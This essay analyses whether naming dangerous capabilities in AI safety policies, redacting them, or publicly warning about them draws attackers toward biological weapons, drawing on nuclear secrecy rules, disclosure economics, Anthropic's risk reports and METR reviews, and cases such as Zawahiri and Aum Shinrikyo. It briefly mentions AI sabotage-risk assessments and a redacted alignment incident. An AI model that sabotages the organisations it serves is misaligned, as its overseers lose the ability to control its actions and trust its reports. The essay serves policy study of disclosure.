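The claim that the band is empty relies on Shevlane and Dafoe's assumption that finding an idea is a matter of capability. That is reasonable for scientific discoveries but fits attention less well, because highly capable people often fail to consider obvious things. A trained microbiologist who wants to hurt people could name every category in the Fink report if asked, yet may never have thought of them in connection with his own plans, so the low value of *f* is irrelevant in his case.

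Shevlane and Dafoe say that whether attackers absorb a publication depends partly on the channel through which it reaches them and on how it is presented. Many more people will read about a category in a headline about a famous company than in an appendix to a funding policy, even if the information is the same.

An attacker must also believe what he reads, and much of what has been published about AI and weapons is contradictory. A 2023 experiment found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with the help of a language model and plans written with only the internet. In its 2025 essay, Anthropic reported a similar exercise in which people with access to its Claude 4 models received much higher scores and made substantially fewer critical errors than people with only the internet. The second result would have been new to someone who had read the first, and it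 came from the company that built and tested the models.

The same essay also describes a trial of basic laboratory work that Anthropic ran in 2024 with eight participants. Anthropic found no evidence that its model helped, but the participants without the model also did surprisingly well. It suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people have claimed, while stressing that the trial was very small and the tasks simple. That suggestion might encourage a reader who had been discouraged by the obstacle. Although Anthropic was open about its doubts and mentioned that its own staff disagree about how large the risk is, the essay contains far more that could encourage an attacker than the thresholds it defends do.

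### The nuclear no-comment rule

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has long treated official confirmation as potentially harmful even when the information is already public. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), as displayed in the Code of Federal Regulations on 9 July 2026, states that people with access to classified nuclear information "must not confirm or expand upon" the classification status or technical accuracy of such information in the open literature. The stated reason is that a comment can cause greater damage by confirming the information's location, classified status or accuracy.

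One objection to this view is that published information isn't necessarily believed. Books and websites describe nuclear weapons, for example, but some of the descriptions are wrong. An official who says which ones are right adds no new fact about physics, but saves a weapons programme from having to test the others.

The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) gives staff practical guidance and defines a comment as any activity that would let an unauthorised person find the classified information or confirm that it is classified or accurate. Staff may read such material and collect public articles on a subject like uranium centrifuges, but they may not collect only the articles that contain classified information, because the selection would show which ones matter. They may cite a well-known book that contains some classified information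 if most of the book is harmless and the citation doesn't point to the sensitive part. The Department also warned that wiping a computer after someone has viewed a classified document online may be counterproductive, because it draws attention to the document.

So at least one institution with a great deal of experience takes attention hazards seriously enough to threaten its own employees with sanctions. But its rule is limited evidence about AI thresholds. The Department of Energy explains what it fears, but neither the regulation nor the guidance gives an example of a comment helping a foreign weapons programme. The Department also accepts that it may have to discuss such documents for reasons of safety or public health. The regulation may also be temporary, since the Department's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) provided for it to expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the Department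 extends it, though public objections could have delayed that change.

Parts of the regulation also support the opposite view, because the Department accepts that some facts are too well known to be worth keeping secret. When officials decide whether to classify new nuclear information, they must consider whether it is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would make the classification system look foolish. A leak does not automatically declassify information, but if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, a senior official will examine whether to declassify it.

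The Department does not object to naming categories. The regulation names the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the production of the special materials they need, as the subjects it protects. The 2014 guidance gives the explosive power of weapons and the location of stockpiles as examples of classified subjects. Staff must not confirm a particular document, or the accuracy of a particular fact within it. The Department thus discusses types of capability freely but is careful about particular steps, and the published AI thresholds stop at roughly the same point. A developer could therefore follow the nuclear example and keep its present thresholds almost word for word.

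The nuclear comparison is more troubling for a developer's announcements about its own models. Like an official with a security clearance, a company that has tested a model privately knows which public speculations are true. When it announces that the model has reached a threshold, it confirms one of those speculations.

### How much attention is left to gain

Defenders of naming have a good reply to the worry about noticing. If thousands of articles have already named a category, few attackers can still be unaware of it, so hardly anyone will learn of it from the next article. Suppose an attacker has a chance *q* of seeing any given article, independently of the others. After *N* articles, a fraction *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup> of attackers will see the next one without having seen any before. If *q* is one in 1,000, one attacker in 1,000 learns of the category from the first article. After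 3,000 articles, about 95% of attackers have seen at least one, and only about one in 20,000 learns of the category from the next.

This view is reasonable for subjects that the general press covers constantly, and AI-assisted bioterrorism is becoming one. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, a digest of biosecurity news, lists an article from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists headlined "AI Executives Worry About Their Technologies Aiding Bioterrorists". Anyone who reads that headline learns the substance of the main threshold at every large AI company without opening a safety policy.

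The calculation is too generous where articles share the same readers. If half of all attackers never read scientific or policy literature, 3,000 articles in specialist journals won't reach them, and a newspaper story about a company's threshold could be the first they hear of the idea. A long list of academic references is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an idea is well known. Publications that reach a mass audience are much stronger evidence. Many of them discuss the broad danger of biological weapons, but very few may mention an entry in a table in a computational biology journal.

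Familiarity with an idea also does not make an endorsement of it less persuasive. An attacker who has repeatedly heard and dismissed an idea could change his mind after one sentence from a credible developer, but only if the sentence concerned something he doubted. Hardly anyone doubts that a novice with a working biological weapon would be dangerous, so the core threshold gives an attacker little new confirmation. A narrower statement that identified one obstacle among many as the decisive one would give him much more, even if every obstacle were already in the textbooks.

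Some developers may conclude that they should name the broad category and say nothing more specific, but the Department of Energy's experience suggests that this is hard to do. Its guidance warns that staff can confirm classified information by the "selective use" of "no comment", since a person who answers nine questions and declines the tenth reveals something about the tenth. The Department advises staff to refuse whole types of question with a stock phrase, whether or not the particular answer is sensitive.

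## The view that visible redaction reveals more than a name

A black bar in a published document can give something away, just as a selective "no comment" does. The publisher was willing to print everything around the bar, so the bar shows that it thought the hidden subject unsafe to mention. People who hold this view think a developer might do better to name a dangerous capability in a dull sentence and move on, because a printed name shows that the publisher thought the subject safe to mention.

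### Reasoning back from a black bar

What a reader learns from a redaction bar depends on what he knows about the publisher's habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company writes a report containing 1,000 items, 100 of which would help an attacker. Its editors black out 90% of the dangerous items and, because they are a little overcautious, 10% of the harmless ones. The published report then has 180 bars, 90 over dangerous items and 90 over harmless ones.

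By redacting items visibly, the editors unintentionally sort the material for a reader who knows these habits. Before he opens the report, he gives any item a 10% chance of being dangerous. He raises that to 50% if the item is redacted and lowers it to about 1.2% if it is printed, because only 10 of the 820 printed items are dangerous.

If the company redacts dangerous items with probability *a* and harmless ones with probability *b*, the odds that a redacted item is dangerous are the original odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. In the example, odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by 9 give even odds. The company can weaken the signal by redacting more harmless items, which raises *b*. This is called pooling, which means treating dangerous and harmless items alike in public so that the treatment does not reveal which is which.

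| Share of harmless items redacted | Bars in a report of 1,000 items | Chance that a redacted item is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 50% |
| 30% | 360 | 25% |
| 45% | 495 | 18% |
| 90% | 900 | 10% |

Complete pooling brings the figure back to 10%, so readers learn nothing from a bar, but it requires the company to black out nine tenths of its report. Partial pooling lowers the chance more per redaction. The first 180 extra harmless redactions cut it from 50% to 25%, and it takes another 540 to reach 10%.

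A company can also pool in the opposite direction, by publishing everything. Publishing test questions or laboratory methods would be reckless, but the big developers already do roughly this with the names of broad categories. Because their thresholds are so alike, a reader can't infer much from any one company's choice to include a category.

What a redaction reveals depends as much on the surrounding text as on the redaction rate. If a company reprinted the Fink report's seven categories of dangerous experiment and blacked out one, anyone could look up the original list and fill in the gap within a minute. They would learn the category's name and that it was the only one of the seven the company considered too dangerous to print. If a black bar covered an untitled paragraph in a 100-page report, readers would have almost nothing to compare it with.

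### Why selective silence tends to fail

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a more general result, Grossman in a paper on warranties and product quality and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. They showed that when people can prove good news at no cost, others take silence as bad news.

In a hypothetical town, equal numbers of restaurants have each hygiene score from 1 to 5, and each restaurant may choose whether to display its score. If nobody displays a score, customers assume an average of 3, so the restaurants with 4 and 5 put theirs in the window. Customers then work out that a blank window means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so the restaurants with 3 display theirs too. The average behind a blank window falls to 1.5, and the restaurants with 2 follow. Only the restaurants with 1 still have blank windows, so customers can infer their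 score without seeing it.

A developer's redactions can unravel in a similar way. The developer has good reason to explain its harmless redactions, because investors, regulators and journalists will otherwise suspect the worst. Each time it explains that a redaction covers a trade secret, fewer redactions remain that might conceal a weapons danger. If it explains all but one, it has identified the dangerous passage.

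The result holds only if readers are suspicious enough of silence, and real people often aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021). Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and mostly withheld it when it wasn't, but many of the players on the other side were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An amateur attacker who sees one redacted report gets no such feedback and may well infer nothing from the redaction. An intelligence service that reads such reports every week is more likely to infer something.

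American records law has a standard way for an agency to refuse a request without revealing whether the records exist. In the 1970s the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the Central Intelligence Agency for records of its efforts to stop the press from reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having such records. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the case in 1976, and lawyers still call this kind of reply a Glomar response.

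The answer "we can neither confirm nor deny" is pure pooling, and it works only if the agency also gives it when it has no records. If an agency said "we have no records" whenever that was true, its refusal to confirm or deny would reveal that records existed. The answer also stops working once officials have discussed the subject publicly. In 2013 the same court refused to let the CIA give this answer about records on drone strikes, because officials' public statements had made it implausible that the agency had no interest in the subject.

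AI developers have already publicly named some of the capabilities that worry them. A company whose safety policy contains a threshold for novel biological weapons, for example, can't sensibly refuse to confirm that concern. It could still refuse to confirm or deny concern about particular steps or agents (a Glomar response), provided it gave the same response about harmless ones.

### What Flyorov noticed in 1942

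An omission can reveal information even when nobody marks it. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger, and they published a short note about it in the American journal *Physical Review*. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to the university library in Voronezh early in 1942 to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, along with the names of the physicists who used to write them. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

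He was right about the cause. From 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit had arranged for American journals to hold back papers on fission. The editors did not announce this or leave blank pages.

Flyorov understood what the gap meant because he knew what should have been there. Fission had been the most exciting subject in physics in 1939, so everyone was very unlikely to have lost interest at once. Someone outside the field could have looked through the same volumes and noticed nothing odd. Flyorov could also infer only that a project existed, not how to carry it out. That inference helped him persuade others, just as an expert's warning might help someone who has to convince a sceptical leader.

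Moscow had better evidence than missing articles, because Soviet spies in Britain had reported on the British bomb project by the autumn of 1941. It is therefore hard to say how much the letter contributed to the decision later in 1942 to restart Soviet work. The silence also did protect some information. In 1940 Leo Szilard pressed a reluctant Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that a fairly common material would work in a reactor. German physicists measured the material themselves, got a less favourable result, and turned to a much scarcer one. Historians disagree about how far this set the German programme back, but on balance the physicists' secrecy seems to have succeeded, even though outsiders could tell that something was being withheld.

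The case also bears on whether omissions should be visible or hidden. Flyorov noticed a hidden omission because a whole literature had disappeared, but a single sentence missing from one company's report would not leave a comparable gap.

### How Anthropic redacts

Most of the recent examples come from Anthropic, largely because it publishes long risk reports that other developers have not matched. Its *Risk Report*, released in February 2026, was the first under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One appendix contains only the heading "[Appendix redacted]" and a footnote that gives the reason as "public safety considerations".

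Anthropic was fairly careful with this redaction. It withheld the appendix's title as well as its text, and the table of contents puts the next appendix on the same page, so a reader can't tell how long the missing passage is. But the reader can see that it falls between an appendix on the company's levels of protection and one on the security of its model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run the model themselves. This might suggest that the passage concerns Anthropic's defences rather than weapons, although an appendix's neighbours are weak evidence about its subject.

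A second redaction in the same report, with the same stated reason, applies to one item in a list of security controls. It is shorter than the missing appendix but probably reveals more, because readers can see which control it concerns.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, gives the reasons more fully. It covers the danger that the model itself might undermine an organisation that uses it, and leaves out deliberate misuse by people. In the introduction, Anthropic says it removed text that would either "directly increase misuse-related risk" or reveal commercially sensitive or proprietary information to a degree that the public benefit did not justify. In its later report on a stronger model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave nearly the same grounds but dropped the word "directly". That may be only an edit. If the company does apply the wider rule,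 each redaction bar becomes a little less informative, because it could cover more kinds of passage.

An introduction that gives two grounds for redaction together is a modest form of pooling, because a reader who sees a redaction doesn't know which ground applies. Anthropic undid this by labelling each redaction separately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which the company provided the full text, counts five redactions. Footnotes attribute four of them to the protection of intellectual property and one to public safety, so a reader can tell which one concerns safety. Without the footnotes, a reader who knew that exactly one of the five did would have had a 20% chance of guessing it.

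METR assessed the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It concluded that in all five cases disclosure would harm Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought the company could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

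METR's review also corrected two of the labels. One passage marked as intellectual property contained none and was only commercially sensitive. METR thought the passage marked as public safety would be better described as "public safety and operational security". These corrections help anyone checking whether Anthropic had been honest, but an attacker can also learn from the second one that the hidden passage concerns how the company protects itself. The review did no obvious harm here, but a reviewer can't correct a vague label without revealing more about the hidden text.

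A reviewer's verdict can make a redaction more or less interesting. METR made the redactions it reviewed less interesting by reporting that the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions. An example of the opposite effect comes from The Next Web, which reports that Anthropic had an instance of its Mythos 5 model check the draft of its August 2026 risk report for omissions and excessive redaction, with access to internal messages and documents. The model criticized the company for fully redacting one incident, although it was among the most informative about the model's alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair.

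That incident concerned alignment, not weapons, so the published criticism did not point terrorists towards anything. But it showed how a redaction can come to seem important. Before the criticism, readers could not tell how much the missing material mattered in a document of well over 100 pages. Afterwards they knew that an insider of sorts ranked it near the top in importance, and The Next Web listed the missing incident among the three things that would settle its doubts about the report. A reviewer who said the same about a redacted passage on weapons would create an attention hazard, even if the complaint was justified.

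Reviewers can't easily avoid this. If METR states in every review that the redactions hardly matter, readers will take a later review without that statement as a warning. The Grossman and Milgrom result applies to reviewers' silence as well as companies'.

### What SB 53 requires

Californian law limits how much pooling a developer can do. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers redactions in section 22757.12(f) of the state's Business and Professions Code. In the documents that the section requires developers to publish, such as safety frameworks, a developer may make redactions that are necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with state or federal law. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in any published version, "to the extent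 permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Under the statute, a developer that redacts text has to give the reason and some idea of what kind of material is missing. Anthropic says its February report may serve some regulatory requirements but isn't designed to satisfy them all, so it is not certain that the statute governs the redactions there. Anthropic's phrase "public safety considerations" does match one of the statute's grounds for redaction.

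Giving a reason for each redaction can undo pooling. In the most heavily redacted version of the invented report, the company blacks out 900 items to hide 90 dangerous ones, so a reader who picks a redacted item has only a 10% chance of picking a dangerous one. If the company then adds a truthful reason to every bar, labeling the 810 harmless items "trade secret" and the 90 dangerous ones "public safety", the chance that a "public safety" item is dangerous is 100%, and the company has withheld the 810 harmless items for nothing.

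"Public safety" can cover a security control or a weakness in a safeguard as easily as a fact about weapons, so the label partly hides what kind of information was removed. How much stays hidden depends on how specifically a developer must describe the "character" of a redaction, a term the statute doesn't define. "A step in the production of a biological weapon" would reveal far more than "security information."

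The qualification about what the underlying concerns permit helps less than one might expect. A developer could decline to describe its most sensitive redaction on the ground that any description would be harmful. But if it described all the others, the undescribed one would stand out. To use the exception safely, it would also have to withhold descriptions of redactions it could explain, and the law doesn't seem to allow that. The law also doesn't seem to allow a developer to redact harmless passages as cover, because it permits only necessary redactions. The developer would have to argue that redacting the harmless passages is necessary to protect the dangerous ones. That argument isn't absurd, but a regulator would be right to be suspicious of it.

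The federal Freedom of Information Act contains much the same compromise. An agency that deletes part of a document before releasing it must mark how much it removed and under which exemption, unless the marking would harm the interest that the exemption protects. Legislators in both cases evidently saw that a label can reveal protected information, but decided that readers should normally have one.

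SB 53 reduces the problem by sending some material to the state instead of the public. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page on the bill's history, large developers must give California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They can submit these confidentially, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public never sees a redacted version. An earlier draft of the bill would also have made developers publish their testing procedures "in specific detail", a phrase absent from the digest of the enacted version. Whatever else the change did, companies that must publish less detail have less to redact.

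### How much a bar gives away

The obvious reply to this view is that a redaction bar reveals only that something exists. Suppose an attacker is considering 100 possible routes. A public statement that names the most dangerous route narrows his list to one. A bar in a chapter that could concern any of 20 routes narrows it only to 20, and a bar in an untitled appendix may not narrow it at all. In this sense, he can never learn more about which route to choose from a bar than from the name underneath it.

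The reply is correct but incomplete. Redaction usually doesn't reveal more than a name would, but it can add a judgement of severity. That judgement matters when the reader can already guess the name, as with the list of seven categories, or as with Flyorov, who knew which branch of physics had disappeared from the journals. Biologists came close to this situation in 2013, when they announced a new type of botulinum toxin and said they were withholding its genetic sequence. A developer that discusses a narrow topic at length and then blacks out its conclusion would be making the same mistake. Anthropic's missing appendix, which has neither a title nor a visible length, is much closer to harmless.

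Deleting a sensitive passage without marking the gap would avoid the small leak that visible redaction may cause, but it damages trust once readers know that a publisher does this. In 2011 the US Department of Justice proposed a rule under which agencies would respond to requests for certain exceptionally sensitive records as if the records did not exist. Civil liberties groups and senators from both parties objected that the government would be lying to citizens, and the department withdrew the proposal within weeks. The law already let agencies withhold most of the records in question, and people objected to the pretence that they didn't exist.

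Readers of AI risk reports make similar allowances. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought somewhat better of the company after reading its August report, which disclosed several embarrassing failures, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He noticed the fully redacted incident and said it might be worse than the ones Anthropic described. He was also uneasy that the company called the failures it described a representative sample. The redaction worried him, but because it was marked, he knew that an incident had been withheld. If he learned that Anthropic also removed things without marking them, he would have to discount the whole report.

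Unmarked omissions also get less scrutiny. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions in that section. The section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, but METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. Reviewers examined every redaction in the sabotage report, but they did not examine the larger amount of material missing from this one because it was not marked as redacted.

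One of those gaps mattered. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in the staff survey as a negative one, which made the staff look more unanimous about the model's limits than they were. An ordinary reader could not have discovered this. METR did so only because Anthropic gave it further information, which is to the company's credit, but few outsiders get that kind of access.

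METR seems to prefer visible redactions in its own work as well. Its agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to remove sensitive information from METR's review before publication, and allowed METR to say that something had been removed. Anthropic removed nothing. It could also have vetoed the review entirely, a power METR wants to end in future.

Hiding an omission also carries a legal risk under SB 53, which forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Leaving out a sentence isn't automatically misleading, but a report that appears complete when it isn't comes closer to being misleading than one with visible redactions.

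A developer that knows in advance it won't publish certain material is better off announcing a rule for the whole category than withholding items one by one. For example, it can say that it never publishes the questions in its biological tests, and then withhold the easy and harmless questions as well as the alarming ones. Readers aren't deceived, because they know that something is missing and why, and an attacker learns nothing about a particular question from its absence. But the developer has to adopt the rule before it has a worrying result. If it adopts the rule in the same month that one of its models does unexpectedly well on a test, readers will conclude that the result prompted the rule.

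## Whether attackers choose weapons because others warn of them

The first two views rest on different guesses about attackers. One is that public alarm gives them ideas or confidence, and the other is that they already had the ideas. Historians know something about how particular people came to want these weapons, but their knowledge is limited.

### Zawahiri's message of April 1999

Late in 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two used computers in Kabul. ArtsJournal (2004), summarising an article he later wrote for The Atlantic, reports that thieves had taken the computers from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November, the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of the desktop, which held nearly a thousand text documents going back to 1997.

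On 15 April 1999, Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atef, who ran al-Qaeda's military committee, to pass on what he thought important from a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy did this by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make the weapons simply, from easily available materials.

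Zawahiri's message is strong, direct evidence that an attention hazard can be real. He was a senior leader writing privately to a colleague, and he had no motive to embarrass American officials. As a surgeon, he had known since medical school that germs kill people, yet by his own account he and his colleagues hadn't thought of using them as weapons until they heard others warn about it. This is evidence against the argument that every competent person already has the idea.

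The message has some weaknesses as evidence. The English wording comes from Cullison's article, most of the documents were in Arabic, and the published version omits passages. MEMRI, a Washington organisation that translates Middle Eastern media, describes Zawahiri messages from a hard drive as often coded and signed with pseudonyms, though it may have been describing a different drive. These weaknesses give little reason to think the message is false, but it would be unwise to base an argument on its exact choice of verb.

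It also isn't clear who "we" were. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, write that the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2025) writes in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan during the same decade. Al-Qaeda therefore can't have first heard of such weapons from American warnings in the late 1990s. Zawahiri may have been talking only about biological weapons, or "we" may have meant only himself and a few associates, since he had led a separate Egyptian group before joining forces with bin Laden.

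George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, gave a different explanation. According to Pita and Gunaratna, he wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in such weapons after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If he was right, the group's interest began with an attack that officials could not have kept secret. The two accounts could both be true, since the Tokyo attack also prompted many of the later warnings.

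### The Defense Secretary's bag of sugar

The message doesn't identify the warnings that Zawahiri had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna think the most likely candidate is one that William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, gave on television in November 1997. He appeared with a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. They also mention an allegation that a photograph of Cohen holding the bag was found in Afghanistan.

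Pita and Gunaratna call the connection possible. Milton Leitenberg, in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), states more firmly that Zawahiri's remark refers to this broadcast. But the message came 17 months after the broadcast, and American officials made many similar statements in those years. If the photograph exists, it shows that somebody in Afghanistan noticed Cohen, but not that he prompted anyone's interest in the weapons.

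Al-Qaeda's later pursuit of anthrax, the agent Cohen had named, is weak evidence that his warning influenced the group's choice. Aum Shinrikyo had tried anthrax several years before the broadcast, and a group that consulted the open literature would probably have come across it early on whatever Cohen had said.

Cohen's warning was more vivid than any published AI threshold. He named an agent, a quantity, a city and a death toll, and held up a prop, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic describe types of help in dry, formal language. But the concern Zawahiri singled out was how easily such weapons could be made, and he mentioned no particular agent. A developer's announcement that its model has reached a threshold also concerns how easily weapons can be made, so leaving out the pathogen's name may not be enough to avoid Cohen's mistake.

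### What came of the programme

Atef and Zawahiri started work in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. By comparison, the 9/11 Commission put the cost of the September 2001 attacks at $400,000 to $500,000. The enemy's warnings may have impressed al-Qaeda's leaders, but not enough for them to spend much money on the work.

Zawahiri thought al-Qaeda should look for a specialist, which he called the fastest, safest and cheapest way. It found a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate, who travelled in Europe on its behalf. He wrote back that he had failed to obtain a dangerous strain and needed more money. Leitenberg, who studied the captured letters, concluded that the man was not prepared to do any laboratory work himself. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army officer with a bachelor's degree, who spent several months on the project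 near Kandahar before American forces arrived in late 2001.

Several months into an early chemical project, Zawahiri called it "wasted effort and money". Accounts differ on how far the biological work got. Leitenberg judged that the group never obtained a usable pathogen. A US presidential commission reported in March 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies believed. It cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of one agent, but said questions remained about their reliability. Harmouch states as fact that the two scientists obtained anthrax strains. Leitenberg's account seems safer because he explains what the documents contain and what they leave out, though he wrote 20 years earlier, when some of the evidence was still secret.

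How much harm the warnings could have done depends on why al-Qaeda failed to make the weapon. If the group was incapable of making it, drawing its attention to the subject did little damage. Harmouch argues that the group had both the ambition and the technical ability, and that American and allied pressure stopped it. If she is right, and if the warnings prompted the effort, they led to a weapons effort that took an invasion to stop.

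### Leitenberg's case against the officials

Leitenberg gave the Zawahiri message the most weight. He was an American scholar of biological weapons, writing for the US Army War College. The federal government had by then committed almost $30 billion in about four years to defence against bioterrorism, with what he considered virtually no analysis of the threat. He argued that officials had told the public since 1995 that a biological attack was a question of when, not whether. He said they had exaggerated how easily terrorists could make such weapons and how many people would die, and had blurred the difference between what a state laboratory and a terrorist group could do.

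He wrote that persistent exaggeration was "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in provoking terrorists' interest in biological weapons, to the extent that they had any. He added that statements by US officials in 1996 and 1997 had provoked al-Qaeda's most senior leaders in this way.

Leitenberg's evidence for al-Qaeda is Zawahiri's message and its supposed link to Cohen. This is enough to show that warnings can contribute to an attacker's interest, but not that they matter more than religious doctrine, revenge, imitation of other attackers or the wish to match a stronger enemy, all of which have some support in al-Qaeda's own statements. Leitenberg was also making a policy argument that alarmism wastes money, and the claim that it creates terrorists strengthened his case. His monograph describes only two serious attempts by terrorist groups to make biological agents, al-Qaeda's and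 Aum's, and Aum's began before the statements he blames.

Leitenberg objected far more to false claims that these weapons are easy to make than to mentions of them, a distinction that often gets lost in arguments over naming. His own monograph discusses the subject for more than a hundred pages. An official who says that these weapons are hard to make, and that the best-funded group to try had failed, also draws attention to them, but gives an attacker a reason to choose something else. Leitenberg did think that publicity itself also did harm, because ten years of public discussion had given terrorist groups suggestions, "at least on a general level", about which paths to follow.

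### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

A similar but older story involves a government. In June 1925 diplomats in Geneva signed a protocol that prohibited the use of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods" in war. Ishii Shiro, a Japanese army doctor, is supposed to have concluded that a weapon the rest of the world wanted to outlaw must be worth having. He later led Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria, which killed thousands of prisoners in experiments and gave the Japanese army the means to spread disease in Chinese cities.

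If the story is true, this was by far the most harmful known case of an attention hazard. The Protocol named a weapon without describing any agent or method, so it belongs at the top of the ladder of specificity, and so many governments signed it that the concern was credible. Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it belonged to the laws of war and did not by itself stop a state from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons. This left a gap for anyone who took the Protocol as a recommendation. Japan signed it but did not ratify it until 1970.

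The evidence about Ishii is much weaker than that about Zawahiri. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, a popular account, presents Ishii's reasoning as fact, while more careful writers present the story as something people say about him. A paper from the 1920s in which Ishii gave this reason would be strong support, but the familiar versions rely on a later report of what he came to believe. Even if he did use the argument, he may have used it because it worked, since a junior officer who wants money for an unfashionable project has good reason to tell his superiors that foreign governments fear it.

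Ishii had other sources of encouragement. In 1928 he began a long tour of research facilities in Europe and the United States, and the army set up his laboratory after he came home. Pacific Atrocities Education reports that he promoted biological weapons as cheaper than conventional ones. German agents had used animal diseases for sabotage during the First World War, so any military doctor who followed his field could have known of the idea before the Geneva talks. At most, the Protocol may have raised his opinion of such weapons.

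Dozens of other governments signed the Protocol. Several later worked on biological weapons, but Britain and the United States, for example, did so mainly because they feared Germany would use them. Zanders argues that by making these methods of warfare illegitimate, the Protocol laid the foundation for the treaties that banned the weapons altogether decades later. So even if the story about Ishii is accurate, it doesn't follow that the diplomats should have kept quiet.

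### Groups that needed no warning

Aum Shinrikyo is the main case on the other side. The cult tried to make and spread two biological agents from 1990 to 1994. It never obtained a strain that could cause disease on the scale it wanted, and it is remembered for its nerve gas instead. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, preached that the world was approaching a final war. In February 1990 he and 24 of his followers stood for the Japanese parliament, and all lost badly. Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and their colleagues, who interviewed cult members in prison for a 2011 study, place the start of the biological programme soon after this defeat.

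Aum's history can be explained without a warning from an American official. A group that expects the apocalypse and has recruited young scientists can decide by itself to seek weapons of mass killing. One can't quite rule out the influence of warnings, because the foreword to Leitenberg's monograph dates the first official American statements about the spread of biological weapons to around 1990, the year Aum began its biological weapons work. But only the dates suggest a link, and there is no document like Zawahiri's to support it.

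Other attackers had even less need of warnings to choose a weapon. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town and made 751 people ill. They hoped to keep voters at home during a local election, so they wanted a temporary illness and had no use for anything that experts feared.

In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Leitenberg wrote in 2005 that the case was the one exception to a record of failure, and that its significance depended on whether the sender came from the US government's defensive research programme. The FBI later concluded that he did and named Bruce Ivins, a government anthrax researcher who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Given his job, he hardly needed public warnings to learn about anthrax. The Justice Department suggested that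 he may have feared for the future of his vaccine research and hoped that an attack would revive interest in it. If so, public attention was one of his goals.

Some attackers choose a weapon because it is easy to get. Peter Bergen writes in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, CTC Sentinel (2026), that al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007. Chlorine was easy to find because people in the region use it to treat water. According to a former CIA officer who worked against the network, the explosions killed people but the gas didn't.

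Harmouch quotes later writings in which al-Qaeda leaders present such weapons as a religious duty, as retaliation for American and Israeli conduct, and as the only way to deter stronger enemies. The leaders have also commented on the economic damage of COVID-19. Nobody could have concealed that the pandemic killed millions of people and shut down the world's largest economies, and this showed what disease can do more persuasively than any company's safety policy.

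Most violent groups have never pursued weapons of mass destruction. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka were among the most inventive terrorist organisations of the late twentieth century and deliberately recruited graduates, but Leitenberg found that they showed no interest in biological weapons. More recently, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. Bergen reports that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that none of this involved weapons of mass destruction. By then AI companies had been warning publicly about biological weapons for several years, but the warnings apparently did not lead these members to pursue such weapons.

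### Counting attacks and hoaxes

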